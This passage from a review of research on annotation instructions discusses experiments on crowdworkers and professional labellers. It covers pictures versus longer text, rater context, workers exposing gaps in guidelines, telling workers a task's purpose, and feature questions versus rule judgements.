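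| The labels will train the emergency brake of a delivery vehicle | Also lets workers reason about new cases and question bad rules | Someone is building such a vehicle |
| The client's name and launch date | Nothing further | The client's plans |

The second description would suit a client with an unannounced product, and a competitor could probably do little with it. The third gives more help with unforeseen cases, but it could reveal too much in a field with only one or two companies, where naming the product identifies the client.

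If a requester worries that knowing the project's purpose might influence workers' answers, leaving out only the client's name doesn't help. The requester could instead explain the purpose after collecting the labels, which respects workers' curiosity but comes too late to help them label or decide whether to take the job.

An anonymous description is also hard to verify, and Kauffman's opt-out box has the same weakness. A worker who objects to military work would be safer if an intermediary that knew the client had to confirm that the description was accurate.

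Workers may want to know the client's name for reasons unrelated to labels. The sociologist Milagros Miceli, who co-wrote the Latin American field studies, told Dias that all workers should know whom they work for and how much profit their work brings in. Knowing the client can also help workers get higher pay. US workers who trained Google's chatbot through Appen knew who the client was, and after they complained and organised with the Alphabet Workers Union, their pay rose from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google ended its contract with Appen a year later, citing efficiency.

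## Experiments on clearer instructions and on letting workers find the gaps

Clearer instructions are the easiest remedy to test, because a requester can improve them without revealing the client or the product. An experimenter gives several groups of workers the same items with different instructions, then compares their labels with answers settled beforehand. Many researchers have done this with MTurk workers and tasks that take a few minutes. A German team also tested professional annotators at outsourcing companies, and surveyed such annotators about what they wanted.

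### What professional annotators asked for

Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, surveyed annotators at five companies. They received 363 responses and dropped 65 that failed attention checks. The remaining 298 annotators blamed poor instructions for problems at work more often than anything else, ahead of trouble concentrating (50%) and poor input data (45%). Most wanted requesters to spend more time and money on instructions, and they expected both fuller text and pictures to improve their labels. They received the survey through their employers, so some may have found it easier to blame the client's instructions than their own managers.

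The team also checked how often the organisers of medical-imaging competitions publish the instructions behind their data. In these competitions, research groups submit algorithms, and the organisers rank them by comparing their output with human labels. The field's main society registered 96 competition tasks in 2020 and 2021. For 20 of them, the organisers had a good reason to keep the instructions private, for example because publication would have helped competitors cheat. For 76% of the rest, the organisers reported no instructions, although the official form includes a request for them.

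As with research papers on language, the annotators may have received instructions that nobody published. Leaving them unpublished still matters, because a ranking can depend on edge cases. If annotators were told to leave out instruments hidden by smoke, an algorithm that finds them will lose points, and its developers won't know why.

### Pictures helped and longer text did not

The experiment tested the two things annotators had said would help. The task was to outline every surgical instrument in frames from videos of keyhole surgery. Rädsch and colleagues chose 234 frames, about half of them by hand to include difficulties such as blur, poor light and crossing instruments. They wrote three sets of instructions.

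| Instructions | Length | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal text | 7 slides, 168 words | Brief definitions and the most common cases |
| Extended text | 10 slides, 446 words | Adds counterexamples and uncommon cases, such as writing laid over the image |
| Extended text with pictures | 16 slides, 961 words | Adds marked-up pictures, including pictures of rare cases |

Four companies and MTurk each labelled all 234 frames four times with each of the three instruction sets, producing 14,040 labelled images. The 864 annotators, 156 of them professionals, each saw only one set. To keep information from leaking between groups, the researchers used the minimal text first and the pictures last, left at least ten days between rounds, and answered no questions about the content.

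They scored each outline with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the worker's outline and the correct one, divided by the sum of the two areas. If the correct outline covers 1,000 pixels, the worker's covers 800 and they share 720, the score is 2 × 720 ÷ 1,800 = 0.8. A score of zero for any instrument counted as a severe error, because the worker had missed the instrument or outlined the wrong thing.

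Extending the text had no significant effect on either measure. Severe errors rose by 0.4% at the median provider, although they fell by 31.7% at one and rose by 14.8% at another. Adding pictures reduced severe errors at all five providers, by 13.6% to 52.3% compared with the extended text. In a statistical model that accounted for differences between images and workers, the odds of a severe error with pictures were 0.37 times the odds under minimal text, with an interval of 0.28 to 0.50. Odds are the chance of an error divided by the chance of no error. If a third of images had a severe error under minimal text, the odds would be 0.5. With pictures, the odds would be 0.185, which means severe errors in about 16% of images.

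Pictures did not significantly improve how closely workers traced the instruments they found, and most of the gain came on difficult images. The pictures probably improved workers' understanding more than their effort, because workers who were only trying harder should also have traced more closely.

Rädsch and colleagues attribute the benefit to the pictures, but the third set of instructions also had more than twice as many words as the second. No group received the minimal text with pictures, so it is unknown whether 168 words and a few good images would work as well.

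### Why annotators were wrong about longer text

Annotators had expected fuller text to help, and several things could explain why it didn't. When they said this, they were answering a general question and probably thinking of bad documents from past projects, whereas even the minimal text in the experiment was competent and covered the common cases. Words may also be a poor way to describe an unfamiliar metal object in a dark, blurred frame. Rädsch and colleagues note that requesters and annotators often have different native languages, so some annotators may have skimmed the extra slides. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

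Workers can know that a document confused them without knowing which change would have fixed it. This is another reason to be cautious about the statements MTurk workers made to Huang and colleagues that they wanted to know the purpose of a question.

Rädsch and colleagues advise requesters who are in doubt to share too much information rather than too little. Their result for text supports only the weaker claim that 278 extra words did no clear harm.

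The provider mattered more than the instructions. Under minimal text instructions, the median company made 307 severe errors on its 936 images and MTurk workers made 549. Across the whole experiment, a professional's odds of a severe error were 0.09 times an MTurk worker's. The MTurk workers were experienced, since the researchers required at least 5,000 accepted tasks and a 98% acceptance rate. Pictures reduced severe errors by 13.6% among MTurk workers and by 34.4% at the median company. They improved the median Dice score by 20.0% among MTurk workers, who started from a lower score, and by 1.7% at the median company.

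Part of the gap between the companies and MTurk may come from how the work was organised. The two groups used different software, and each professional labelled 72 images while each MTurk worker labelled four. At 240 words a minute, the longest instructions take four minutes to read, which is a minute per image on MTurk and about three seconds per image at a company. MTurk workers therefore had much more reason to skim, and with fewer images to label they also had much less chance to practise.

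### Reviewers with the same instructions

Reviewers, the senior staff who check annotators' work at companies, might make up for poor instructions. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Assured*, tested this with 34 reviewers at four companies, who could correct every outline. The paper is not an independent replication of the earlier one, because it uses the same surgical dataset and three sets of instructions, and also reports 708 MTurk workers.

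Review did not substantially improve the outlines made with minimal text instructions. With the fuller instructions, it left the median Dice score unchanged at two companies and raised it by less than 2% at the other two. Most severe errors remained. This is probably largely because the reviewers worked from the same document as the annotators and couldn't enforce rules they didn't have. Review helped more on images with dark, partly hidden or crossing instruments, where a second person can catch what the first missed.

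Rädsch and colleagues conclude that requesters should improve their instructions before paying for more review. They also found that the companies charged between 24.5% and 81.5% of what MTurk cost for the same images, though companies usually cost more. About a fifth of the images from MTurk were spam, meaning deliberately careless work, while the companies produced none.

### How much context raters need

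A rater may have clear instructions and still not know what an item refers to. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) varied this kind of task context in *Context Does Matter*. They used 40 conversations in which one person, playing an automated assistant, recommended films to another. They took one of the assistant's replies from each conversation and had three MTurk workers judge it. For relevance, the workers decided whether the film fitted the user's request. For usefulness, they chose one of three grades and could also see the user's next message.

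Some workers saw only the current exchange, while others also saw part or all of the earlier conversation. In a second phase, workers saw a short substitute for the conversation. The table gives their agreement as Cohen's kappa.

| What raters saw besides the current exchange | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part of the earlier conversation | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All of the earlier conversation | 0.70 | 0.56 |
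| The user's first request, copied word for word | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A summary by the language model GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4's statement of what the user wanted | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Workers who saw no earlier messages rated more replies as relevant, apparently because they had no evidence that the replies were irrelevant. Missing context therefore biased the ratings in one direction, and adding more raters would not correct that bias.

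Siro and colleagues trace the drop in agreement on usefulness to cases where the user's next message clashed with the earlier conversation. For instance, the assistant might recommend a film that had already come up, and the user might say they would watch it. A rater who sees only that exchange will call it a success. A rater who has read the whole conversation may or may not, depending on whether they count repetition against the assistant, which the instructions evidently left open. Context that helps raters understand an item can thus also reveal that the requester forgot to write a rule. In such cases, the lower agreement gives a more accurate picture than the higher agreement among raters who saw less.

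Replies got the same usefulness grade with no context as with full context only 14.6% of the time. Random choices among three grades would match a third of the time, so reading the conversation must have shifted the grades systematically. Usefulness grades for two systems are therefore not comparable if their raters saw different amounts of the conversation.

The first request did surprisingly well, given how much less there was to read. But users in this dataset seldom change their minds during a conversation, which makes the first request unusually informative. Siro and colleagues also had no ratings from the users themselves, so they could measure only agreement. With 40 replies, some of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. GPT-4's substitutes sometimes misrepresented the order of events, and raters complained that its summaries left out the user's emotions. Newer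 models would probably summarise better, but copying a sentence is cheaper and avoids misreporting it.

### What examples teach, and what workers copy

Requesters have long had plenty of advice on writing tasks but much less evidence that it works. Wu and Quinn made this complaint in *Confusing the Crowd* (2017). They examined how workers' opinions of tasks, and how closely requesters followed popular advice, compared with results, including accuracy. Later researchers cite the paper for the finding that examples help. In *Prototype Tasks* (2017), Gaikwad, Chhibber and colleagues had requesters try out a task on a few workers and revise it using the workers' feedback. The revised tasks produced better work.

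Other plausible aids have failed. *WingIt* (Manam and Quinn, 2018) describes Fantasktic, a system that offered inexperienced requesters three kinds of help. Only one, a form that guided them through writing the task, improved workers' answers. A preview showing the task as workers would see it made no difference, and neither did an automatically generated tutorial. The preview may have failed because requesters still knew what they meant by the instructions, even when looking at the worker's screen.

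Examples also have a drawback when the job is to write something. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) looked at 14 datasets of questions that crowdworkers had written to test language models. Requesters had given the workers about eight examples per dataset on average. In the average dataset, 73% of these examples followed a single word pattern, as did about 60% of the questions the workers wrote. In one dataset about how long events last, all three examples used the words "how long", and so did 88% of the test questions.

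Some of that is the natural way to ask. To find out how much, Parmar and colleagues had ten graduate students write questions with and without the examples. The share of duration questions that used "how long" rose from 38% without the examples to 68% with them. For a second dataset, the share that used the pattern "What is the name" rose from 8% to 32%. The sample is tiny and the students were not crowdworkers, but the increases are large.

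This narrowness can hide a model's weaknesses. On one dataset of questions about numbers in a text, a model trained only on questions that followed the pattern scored 75.7 on similar questions and 31.8 on questions that did not follow it. The gap disappeared when the training data included both kinds. Larger models were generally less affected.

In both kinds of work, people follow the examples they are shown. This helps a requester who wants everyone to apply the same boundary between "cyclist" and "pedestrian", but a company that shows 500 professionals the same three example prompts may get back 500 variations on them. Parmar and colleagues suggest giving each writer a different random selection from a growing pool of examples. Adding more examples to a fixed set may not be enough, because several of the datasets in which workers exaggerated the pattern in the examples had more examples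 than average.

### Find-Resolve-Label, step by step

For labelling, the hard part is choosing which examples to show, because requesters can't illustrate a confusion they haven't thought of. Pradhan and colleagues designed a three-stage procedure in which workers first look for these confusions.

1. Find. Workers read the draft instructions, such as "Is there a dog in this image?", along with one ambiguous example from the requester. They search the web for another image whose label is unclear and give it a short tag, such as "toy dog".
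2. Resolve. The requester looks through the images and clicks to mark some as "yes" and some as "no". It can ignore the rest.
3. Label. Software adds the chosen examples to the instructions, and a new group of workers labels the data. If the labels are still poor, the requester can repeat the first two stages.

Workers were reasonably good at the first stage once they understood it, but in pilots some misunderstood and submitted ambiguous pictures that had nothing to do with dogs. In the main test, 15 workers searched alone and another 15 could see what earlier workers had found. Nine of the first group's examples made sense, compared with 14 of the second group's. Only four from the first group and five from the second were both new and likely to be useful, so sharing mainly helped people understand the job.

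The researchers learned from a few of the workers' finds. One worker tagged a Chihuahua "toy dog", and the team learned that the term also refers to small breeds. Another submitted a photograph of a man, which the researchers took for spam until they recognised him as the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter. A requester in a hurry would probably have rejected that worker.

To test the effect on labels, Pradhan and colleagues created six tasks from the same 40 images by asking three questions, each with two possible meanings. Nine workers labelled each image in each of five conditions. Workers saw no examples in one condition and random examples in another. In the other three, they saw ambiguous examples as pictures, as tags, or as both. Other experimenters have told workers why the requester wanted the labels, but Pradhan and colleagues did not do so in any condition. The table shows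 the percentage of correct labels.

| Question and intended meaning | No examples | Random examples | Ambiguous pictures | Tags | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog: real dogs only | 75.6 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 91.0 | 91.4 |
| Dog: wolves and foxes too | 70.1 | 66.4 | 89.5 | 91.0 | 87.0 |
| Fake dog: animals that look like dogs | 47.8 | 59.0 | 68.5 | 79.0 | 81.8 |
| Fake dog: toys, statues, cartoons and other objects | 78.7 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
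| Toy dog: small breeds | 69.1 | 78.7 | 89.2 | 91.0 | 88.3 |
| Toy dog: children's toys | 92.9 | 96.0 | 93.5 | 96.9 | 96.6 |
| Average of the six | 72.4 | 78.1 | 85.8 | 89.3 | 88.6 |

Examples helped most when the requester meant something workers did not expect. Nearly everyone understood "toy dog" as a plaything without help, so there was little to gain. For "fake dog" in the sense of a lookalike animal, examples raised accuracy from 47.8% to 81.8%. Pradhan and colleagues had listed that meaning as the more intuitive of the two, but workers did not find it so, which suggests that requesters are poor judges of what is obvious to workers.

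The results also confirm that majority voting can produce wrong labels, as in the worked example. With random examples, workers who should have counted wolves and foxes as dogs labelled 98.6% of the clear images correctly but only 41.7% of the ambiguous ones, and the majority of nine workers was wrong on the ambiguous images.

Workers also applied the examples to things they had not seen. In the same task, after learning that a robot dog was a "no", the three groups labelled between 89% and 100% of stuffed toys correctly, up from 22% with random examples. Wolves and foxes remained difficult, perhaps because workers couldn't tell from a picture of one wolf how to label a fox. Accuracy on them rose from 15% to 44% with pictures and 74% with tags. On one group of miscellaneous unusual items that no example covered, accuracy fell slightly, from 82% to 76% with pictures and 80% with tags.

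Words did better than pictures here, whereas the surgical annotators benefited only when pictures accompanied the words. This is probably because everyone knows what a statue of a dog looks like and only needs to be told whether it counts as a dog. A tag marked "no" is in effect a one-line rule. Few annotators know what a surgical instrument looks like when another one covers half of it, so they need to see it. A requester can therefore choose pictures when workers fail to recognise something, and rules when they can't guess how to classify it.

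These gains are probably larger than they would be in a normal project. The researchers acted as requesters, and they built the set of 40 test images partly from ambiguous examples that workers had found, so edge cases were unusually common.

### Who finds the gap and who settles it

Several other systems get workers to expose gaps in instructions, but they differ in who makes the final decision and in what their designers measured.

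| System | Who finds the gap | Who settles it | What the designers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find-Resolve-Label | Workers, by searching before labelling starts | The requester | Accuracy of labels |
| Revolt | Workers, by disagreeing about items and explaining why | The requester, after labelling | Accuracy of labels and cost |
| WingIt | Workers, while doing the task | The worker guesses, and the requester may confirm or correct | Accuracy of answers and time taken |
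| Sprout | Workers, by examining items on which others disagreed | The requester, by rewriting the instructions | Requesters' preferences and experts' ratings of the instructions |

In *Revolt*, Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) tried to do without full guidelines. Workers label the items, explain their choices where they disagree, then read one another's explanations and sort the disputed items into groups. For the street images, they might group people standing beside bicycles separately. The client could then count the whole group as cyclists and change its mind later without paying for new labels. This method produced good labels but cost more initially. Workers who collaborated were more accurate than those who did not, and cost less.

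The method suits requesters who don't yet know what they want, like many of those Harvey and colleagues interviewed. But Bragg, Mausam and Weld (2018) point out in *Sprout* that it becomes too expensive for large datasets, because workers have to explain every disputed item. They add that the tests simulated the requesters, so nobody observed a real client making sense of the groups.

WingIt is the clearest test of whether workers can fill the gaps themselves. Manam and Quinn wrote 34 small web-search tasks with 65 deliberate ambiguities. In one task, workers had to find when "the Harry Potter movie" came out, but were not told which film or country. Some workers could post a question with their best guess at the answer, and others could edit the instructions directly. In both cases, workers either waited up to three minutes for the requester's reply or carried on with their guess, which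 later workers saw as part of the instructions. A correct guess earned a bonus of 10 cents and a wrong one 5 cents.

Workers who had no way to ask questions answered correctly 39% of the time. When they could ask or edit but nobody replied, they did so 41% or 40% of the time, no real improvement. When the requester replied, this rose to 63% or 64%. Workers usually noticed that something was ambiguous but often guessed the requester's meaning wrong, and a wrong guess then misled the next worker, as a mistaken guide could on the Venezuelan platforms. Workers also raised more points when they knew someone would answer, an average of 2.7 compared with 1.9.

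The result casts some doubt on TaskMate, a 2019 system that Pradhan and colleagues describe briefly, in which workers identify and resolve ambiguities in the text before labelling begins. Workers can fix a typing error or an unclear sentence, but they can't work out which country's release date someone else has in mind.

Sprout leaves the decision with the requester and saves time by organising the problems that workers report. Workers label a sample, and software picks out the items on which they disagree. Other workers then judge whether each item has more than one defensible answer. If they think so, they propose a rule, and if not, they write a test question with an explanation. The software groups the proposals and shows the requester the most common confusions first. It keeps the workers' descriptions of the problem but discards their views on which label is right. New workers must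 then pass a short tutorial and test before they start.

Eleven students tried both Sprout and a rival tool, in which they sorted the items themselves without feedback from workers. Most preferred Sprout. Two experts then rated the instructions on a five-point scale without knowing which tool had produced them. For a task about pictures of cars, one expert gave Sprout's instructions an average of 4.0 and the rival's 2.8, and the other gave 3.2 and 2.0. With so few people, even gaps that large could be due to chance (p = 0.11), and for a task about travel websites there was no difference. Bragg and colleagues could not measure the accuracy of labels because each student had their own idea of what counted as a car.

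The experts gave higher marks to instructions that covered more kinds of ambiguous item. Such coverage looks like a doubtful substitute for accuracy, because the extended text in the later surgical experiment also covered more cases and did not reduce errors. Park and colleagues (2024) found that a more recent tool for revising a set of labels helped 16 machine-learning practitioners explore feedback from crowdworkers and notice edge cases, but this doesn't show that annotators then labelled better.

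### From ten-image tasks to long expert work

Almost all of this evidence comes from jobs that take minutes and have one right answer per item. A lawyer who spends two hours writing a rubric for legal advice is doing a different kind of work, and some of the methods suit it better than others.

Asking questions takes up a smaller share of the time on longer tasks. In WingIt, the median worker took 173 seconds when a requester was available and 136 seconds when one wasn't, an increase of about a quarter. Waiting three minutes would add only 2.5% to a two-hour task. The reply has to contain a decision, though. If the manager's reply doesn't, the lawyer is no better off than a WingIt worker who got no answer. Careful instructions and tutorials are also more worthwhile when people stay on a project, because they can apply what they read to more items.

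Finding gaps through disagreement becomes expensive when the workers are specialists, because Revolt and Sprout both need several people to label the same item. Three lawyers at $150 an hour would cost $900 for a single two-hour item, before any discussion of why they disagreed. Searching for hard cases in advance, as in Find-Resolve-Label, would probably be better value, although specialists would have to think of the cases themselves instead of searching the web for pictures, and only other specialists could tell a real ambiguity from a mistake.

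Pradhan and colleagues modelled their method on an older routine for such work. At the Linguistic Data Consortium, an organisation that produces language datasets, trusted annotators label a sample, discuss disagreements until they reach consensus, update the guidelines and start again. The crowd version is meant to be a cheaper substitute, but the researchers did not test it against the original. A requester that already employs a stable team of experts has less reason to use the crowd version.

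A language model could sort annotators' objections and draft rules from them. Sprout grouped complaints automatically in 2018 with far simpler software. But unless the requester supplied the information, a model would have no more basis for choosing a rule than WingIt's workers, who failed because they lacked a fact about what the requester wanted. The model's draft might also sound more settled than a worker's question, so a busy requester could approve it without noticing that there was a choice to make.

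Professional work also needs more direct testing. Rädsch presented both of his team's studies at MIDL's workshop *Medical Data Annotation Practices* (2025), whose programme still described the role of instructions and quality checks as underexplored.

The experiments also made it safe to point out a problem. Find-Resolve-Label paid people to look for ambiguities, and WingIt paid a bonus even for a wrong guess. The annotator in India who could not tell whether an item was a film or a video game skipped it because a mistake would have lowered her accuracy score. Giving her office the same software would probably change little unless her employer also stopped timing her while she wrote a question and left the item out of her score until someone had answered the question.

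## Experiments on telling workers the purpose

A requester can write good rules and illustrate hard cases without saying what the labels are for. Many MTurk workers say that knowing the purpose would help them. Researchers have tested whether it does, but the earliest experiments presented the purpose as a reason to care about the job, which may not help workers choose between two labels.

### Marking cells for cancer research

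Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, posted a job on MTurk under an alias. They hired 2,471 people, 1,318 in the United States and 1,153 in India, none of whom knew it was an experiment. Workers had to watch a three-minute video without pay and pass a quiz. They then clicked on the centres of 90 cells in each image. The first image paid ten cents, the second nine, and so on down to two cents, and workers could stop after any image.

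Software randomly assigned each worker to one of three versions. In the first, the video explained that workers would be helping researchers identify tumour cells. In the second, it gave no purpose and called the cells "objects of interest". The third was the same as the second, but it also told workers that the requester was testing its system and would pay them but save none of their labels.

| | Purpose given | No purpose | Labels discarded |
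|---|---|---|---|
| Workers assigned | 845 | 798 | 828 |
| Labelled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labelled five or more | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Images per worker who labelled any | 7.12 | 6.11 | 5.94 |
| Average hourly pay | $1.34 | $1.41 | $1.49 |
| Cells marked within five pixels of the centre | 93.0% | 90.4% | 88.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |

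Knowing the purpose made people do more work. For every 100 workers who began, the purpose group labelled about 574 images, 23% more than the no-purpose group's 466 or so. Slightly more people in the purpose group stayed past the video and quiz, but most of the increase came from people who carried on for longer. Workers who knew that their labels would be thrown away were a little less likely to start, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). Those who did start labelled about as many images as the no-purpose group.

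The purpose group earned seven cents an hour less than the no-purpose group, a gap that could be due to chance. The pay schedule would tend to produce such a gap anyway, because pay fell as workers continued, from 40 cents in total for the first five images to 16 cents for the next five. Chandler and Kapelner conclude that people will accept lower pay for meaningful work. This gives requesters a reason to mention a good cause apart from any effect on accuracy, since some of the extra images cost only two cents each.

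### Why the effect on accuracy is uncertain

In the table, the purpose group appears about 2.5 percentage points more accurate than the no-purpose group at either distance. Those averages give each worker equal weight, but Chandler and Kapelner's main analysis gives each image equal weight, so a person who labelled 30 images counts 30 times as much as a person who labelled one. In that analysis, the difference at two pixels is 0.7 points, with a 95% interval from about −2.6 to 4.0, and they report no significant effect.

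Workers became much less accurate after their tenth image, and more people in the purpose group continued past that point. This may explain part of the discrepancy, but adjusting for it and several other factors raises the difference only to 1.4 points, which is still not significant. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, counting each worker once, gives a significant difference (p ≈ 0.02). So a client would probably have noticed little change in the average label, but the experiment doesn't rule out that the average worker took slightly more care.

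Discarding the labels had a clearer effect, lowering accuracy at two pixels by 7.2 points when counted by image, with a similar drop in both countries. This was to be expected, since these workers had no reason to aim carefully. Workers who heard nothing about the purpose, however, did not behave as though the job was pointless. One later told the researchers about assuming that the objects were cells. People who are told no purpose may assume a plausible one, at least when the pictures look medical, which would reduce the measured effect of stating the real purpose.

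Workers who left before finishing an image had no accuracy score, and there were more of them in the no-purpose group. If the 4.4% of workers whom the purpose persuaded to stay were careless and hit only 40% of cells, the other workers in the purpose group would have averaged 69.2%, compared with 67.6% for the whole group. That 1.6-point change is more than half of the 2.5-point difference. If the extra workers were unusually keen, the bias would be in the opposite direction.

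### What else the purpose group heard

The purpose group received thanks and reminders as well as information about the job's purpose. Every video opened with thanks for taking part, but only this group heard that the requester appreciated their help. Their video ended with further thanks and with praise for the "selfless contributions" of people like them. They heard words such as "tumour" and "cells" 16 times before their first image, and saw eight on-screen reminders while they worked and a photograph of a researcher between images. The extra output could have come from the information, the gratitude, the reminders or a combination of these.

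Knowing the purpose also could have clarified almost nothing about the task, because the video told all three groups that each target was blue and round with a red border, and showed them an example. It also told them all to count a cell whose border was incomplete, though only the purpose group heard that the cell had probably broken off. Chandler and Kapelner had built the images in Photoshop from clusters of unambiguous cells, so that every image would be about equally difficult. This made accuracy easy to measure, but it left out ambiguous cells, where knowing the purpose could have changed a careful worker's answer.

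The result is therefore compatible with the view that a complete rule is enough, but we can learn little from it about the man beside the bicycle. The cause was also unusually appealing, and workers may be less moved to learn that their labels will improve an online shop's search results. Chandler and Kapelner expect their findings to apply to other short-term work but not to long-term employment, where people depend on the job and a manager may decide how many images they label.

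The labels were presumably of no use to cancer researchers, because the images were composites. Workers could not have known this, and the experiment shows that a requester can benefit from telling workers an inspiring story whether or not it is true.

Rogstadius, Kostakos and colleagues, in *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance* (2011), had tested a similar idea while also varying pay. Earlier research had found that higher pay made people more willing to accept a task, or quicker at it, but did not improve the quality of their work. Rogstadius and colleagues expected that presenting the task as a way to help others would improve quality. Their workers looked for malaria parasites in images of blood, on behalf of either a non-profit or a company. Those who believed they were working for the non-profit were more accurate, while higher pay did not improve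 accuracy.

This conflicts with Chandler and Kapelner's main result on accuracy, but the two experiments compared different things. Both groups in Rogstadius and colleagues' experiment knew roughly what they were looking for and why it mattered medically, so the main difference was who would benefit. Knowing which organisation that was would not help a worker decide whether a dark spot was a parasite, so if the non-profit improved accuracy, it probably did so by making people more careful.

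### Knowing the goal but not the rule

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, came closer to testing whether workers can use a purpose to guide a decision. They recruited 307 people through Prolific, a platform for research participants, and asked each of them to decide whether the building entrances in 100 photographs were "barrier-free".

One group received only the goal, which was that a wheelchair user must be able to get in without another person's help. Another received detailed rules based on German building standards. The entrance had to be free of steps, though a doorstep of up to two centimetres was acceptable, and any ramp had to be safe, easy to use and fitted with a handrail. A third group received vaguer rules that allowed a "small" doorstep and did not mention handrails.

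Workers given the detailed rules labelled 85.6% of the images correctly, compared with 76.8% for those given the vaguer rules and 74.9% for those given only the goal. Most of the improvement therefore came from the details missing from the vaguer rules, which workers could hardly have worked out themselves. Following the rules took longer, at 2.95 seconds per image instead of 2.56.

The comparison favours the rules, because one of the researchers had used them to decide the correct answers. A worker who knew only the goal might reasonably think that someone in a wheelchair could manage a gentle ramp with no handrail. That answer would count as wrong, even if a wheelchair user agreed with it. Laux and colleagues measured how well people reproduced a standard, which is harder to do from a goal than from the standard itself. They did not measure which instructions would produce a better map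 for wheelchair users.

Half the workers in each group could also earn a £3 bonus if they correctly labelled eight out of ten randomly chosen images. Offering the bonus raised overall accuracy only from 78.2% to 80.1%, and the effect was significant only among workers who had the detailed rules, as one would expect if the others were already trying but didn't know how to label borderline images. A worker with the average accuracy of the goal-only group would have had about a 52% chance of earning the bonus, compared with 84% for a worker with the average accuracy of the detailed-rules group.

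The detailed rules never mentioned wheelchairs, and no group received both the rules and the goal. The experiment therefore can't show whether the goal would have helped with entrances the rules didn't settle, such as a ramp that had a handrail but was too steep to be "easy to use". Every group received one or the other, so it is also unclear how much the goal helped on its own.

### Asking about a feature and asking about a rule

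The intended use of the labels can also change which question the requester should ask. Balagopalan and colleagues invented four codes of conduct like those that schools, landlords and websites enforce. Any one of three features was enough to break each code.

| Setting | Features that break the code | Average gap between questions |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing at a school or office | High skin exposure; text or images on the clothes; short shorts or a short skirt | About 10 points |
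| School meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | About 20 points |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance | About 20 points |
| Comments in an online forum | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language | About 10 points |

The researchers gathered 2,000 photographs or comments for each setting. In total, 3,373 MTurk workers in the United States and Canada took part. For each item, 20 workers answered a yes-or-no question about each feature without seeing the code, and software recorded a violation if a worker said yes to any question. Another 20 workers read the code, decided whether the item broke it, and then marked the features behind their decision.

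Workers found more violations when they didn't know there was a code, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The table shows the average size of the difference, in either direction, in the share of workers whose answers implied a violation. Most of the differences were in the same direction. On average, the feature questions produced between 15 and 20 percentage points more violations for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points more for clothing and comments. The two methods gave significantly different results for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. They differed significantly for 63% of the meals that workers disagreed about.

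Part of the gap may arise because workers who judge each feature separately have more chances to make a mistake than workers who make one overall judgement. If a worker wrongly says yes to each of three absent features 5% of the time, software that counts any yes as a violation will record a false one 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). But this can't explain the whole gap, because workers who knew the code also said yes less often to 11 of the 12 individual features. The gap would probably be smaller in a random sample, because the researchers chose items in which at least one feature was arguably present.

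Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation. Ruling that a medium-sized dog may not live in a building could harm its owner, whereas calling the dog large is only a poor description. They did not test this explanation, and their experiment put no real owner or diner at risk. If they are right, the direction of the effect should depend on the product. A worker labelling images for an emergency brake, for instance, should lean towards marking a doubtful shape as a person.

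The difference in labels also affected the models trained on them. Models trained on answers to the feature questions predicted violations less accurately and wrongly flagged more items than models trained on direct judgements. The average loss of accuracy was equivalent to corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For the forum comments, switching to direct judgements improved a small model's accuracy by 5.5%, while replacing it with a larger model trained on the feature-question labels improved accuracy by only 2.1%. The researchers scored the models against the direct judgements, which is reasonable for a system meant to reproduce people's decisions about rules.

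Someone building a search engine for dog photographs should ask workers whether a dog is large, while someone building a system to screen tenants' pets should ask whether it breaks the pet code. The same photograph can therefore have two defensible labels, and a label collected for one use may be wrong for the other.

The requester has to know how the labels will be used in order to write the right question, but a worker who receives that question may not need to know. An additional group in the same study provides some evidence for this. These workers answered the feature questions with instructions that explained why the requester was asking, for example to evaluate whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". For meals and dogs, their answers did not differ significantly from those of workers who had no such explanation. In all four settings, their answers still differed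 from direct judgements. For comments, the share of items with significantly different results rose from about 4% to 10%.

In MIT's *Study: AI models fail to reproduce human judgements about rule violations*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, the paper's senior author, said that people would label features differently if they knew the features would be used for a judgement. The experiment complicates that remark, because workers who were told about an office or school had a fair idea of this use, yet their answers still did not match direct judgements. They did not know, however, that a single yes would count as a violation. Telling them so, while still asking only about the features, would show whether knowing the consequence changes their answers or only the form of the question does.

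### One standard or many views

The purpose also determines whether workers should agree. A social media company enforcing its own policy needs prescriptive annotation, in which all workers apply one standard. A survey of opinions needs descriptive annotation, in which workers give their own views. Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" differently, for questions about features, and would apply it to both kinds of annotation.

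Röttger and colleagues illustrated the choice with 60 annotators in three groups of 20. Each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

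The third group is the most relevant to everyday data work. Its question implied a single standard, but the short definition did not explain that standard well enough, and the workers agreed with each other no more than those who gave personal opinions. Workers in both groups also tended to disagree about the same posts. A requester with such a dataset might think its labels follow a policy when they are 20 people's opinions. The labels would not make a good opinion survey either, because the requester did not ask for opinions.

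Detailed guidelines clearly made workers more consistent. The experiment doesn't show that the guidelines set the right boundary between labels, and no group was told what the labels were for. As with the dogs, the requester used the purpose to choose a question and write the rules, and workers could follow those rules without knowing the purpose.

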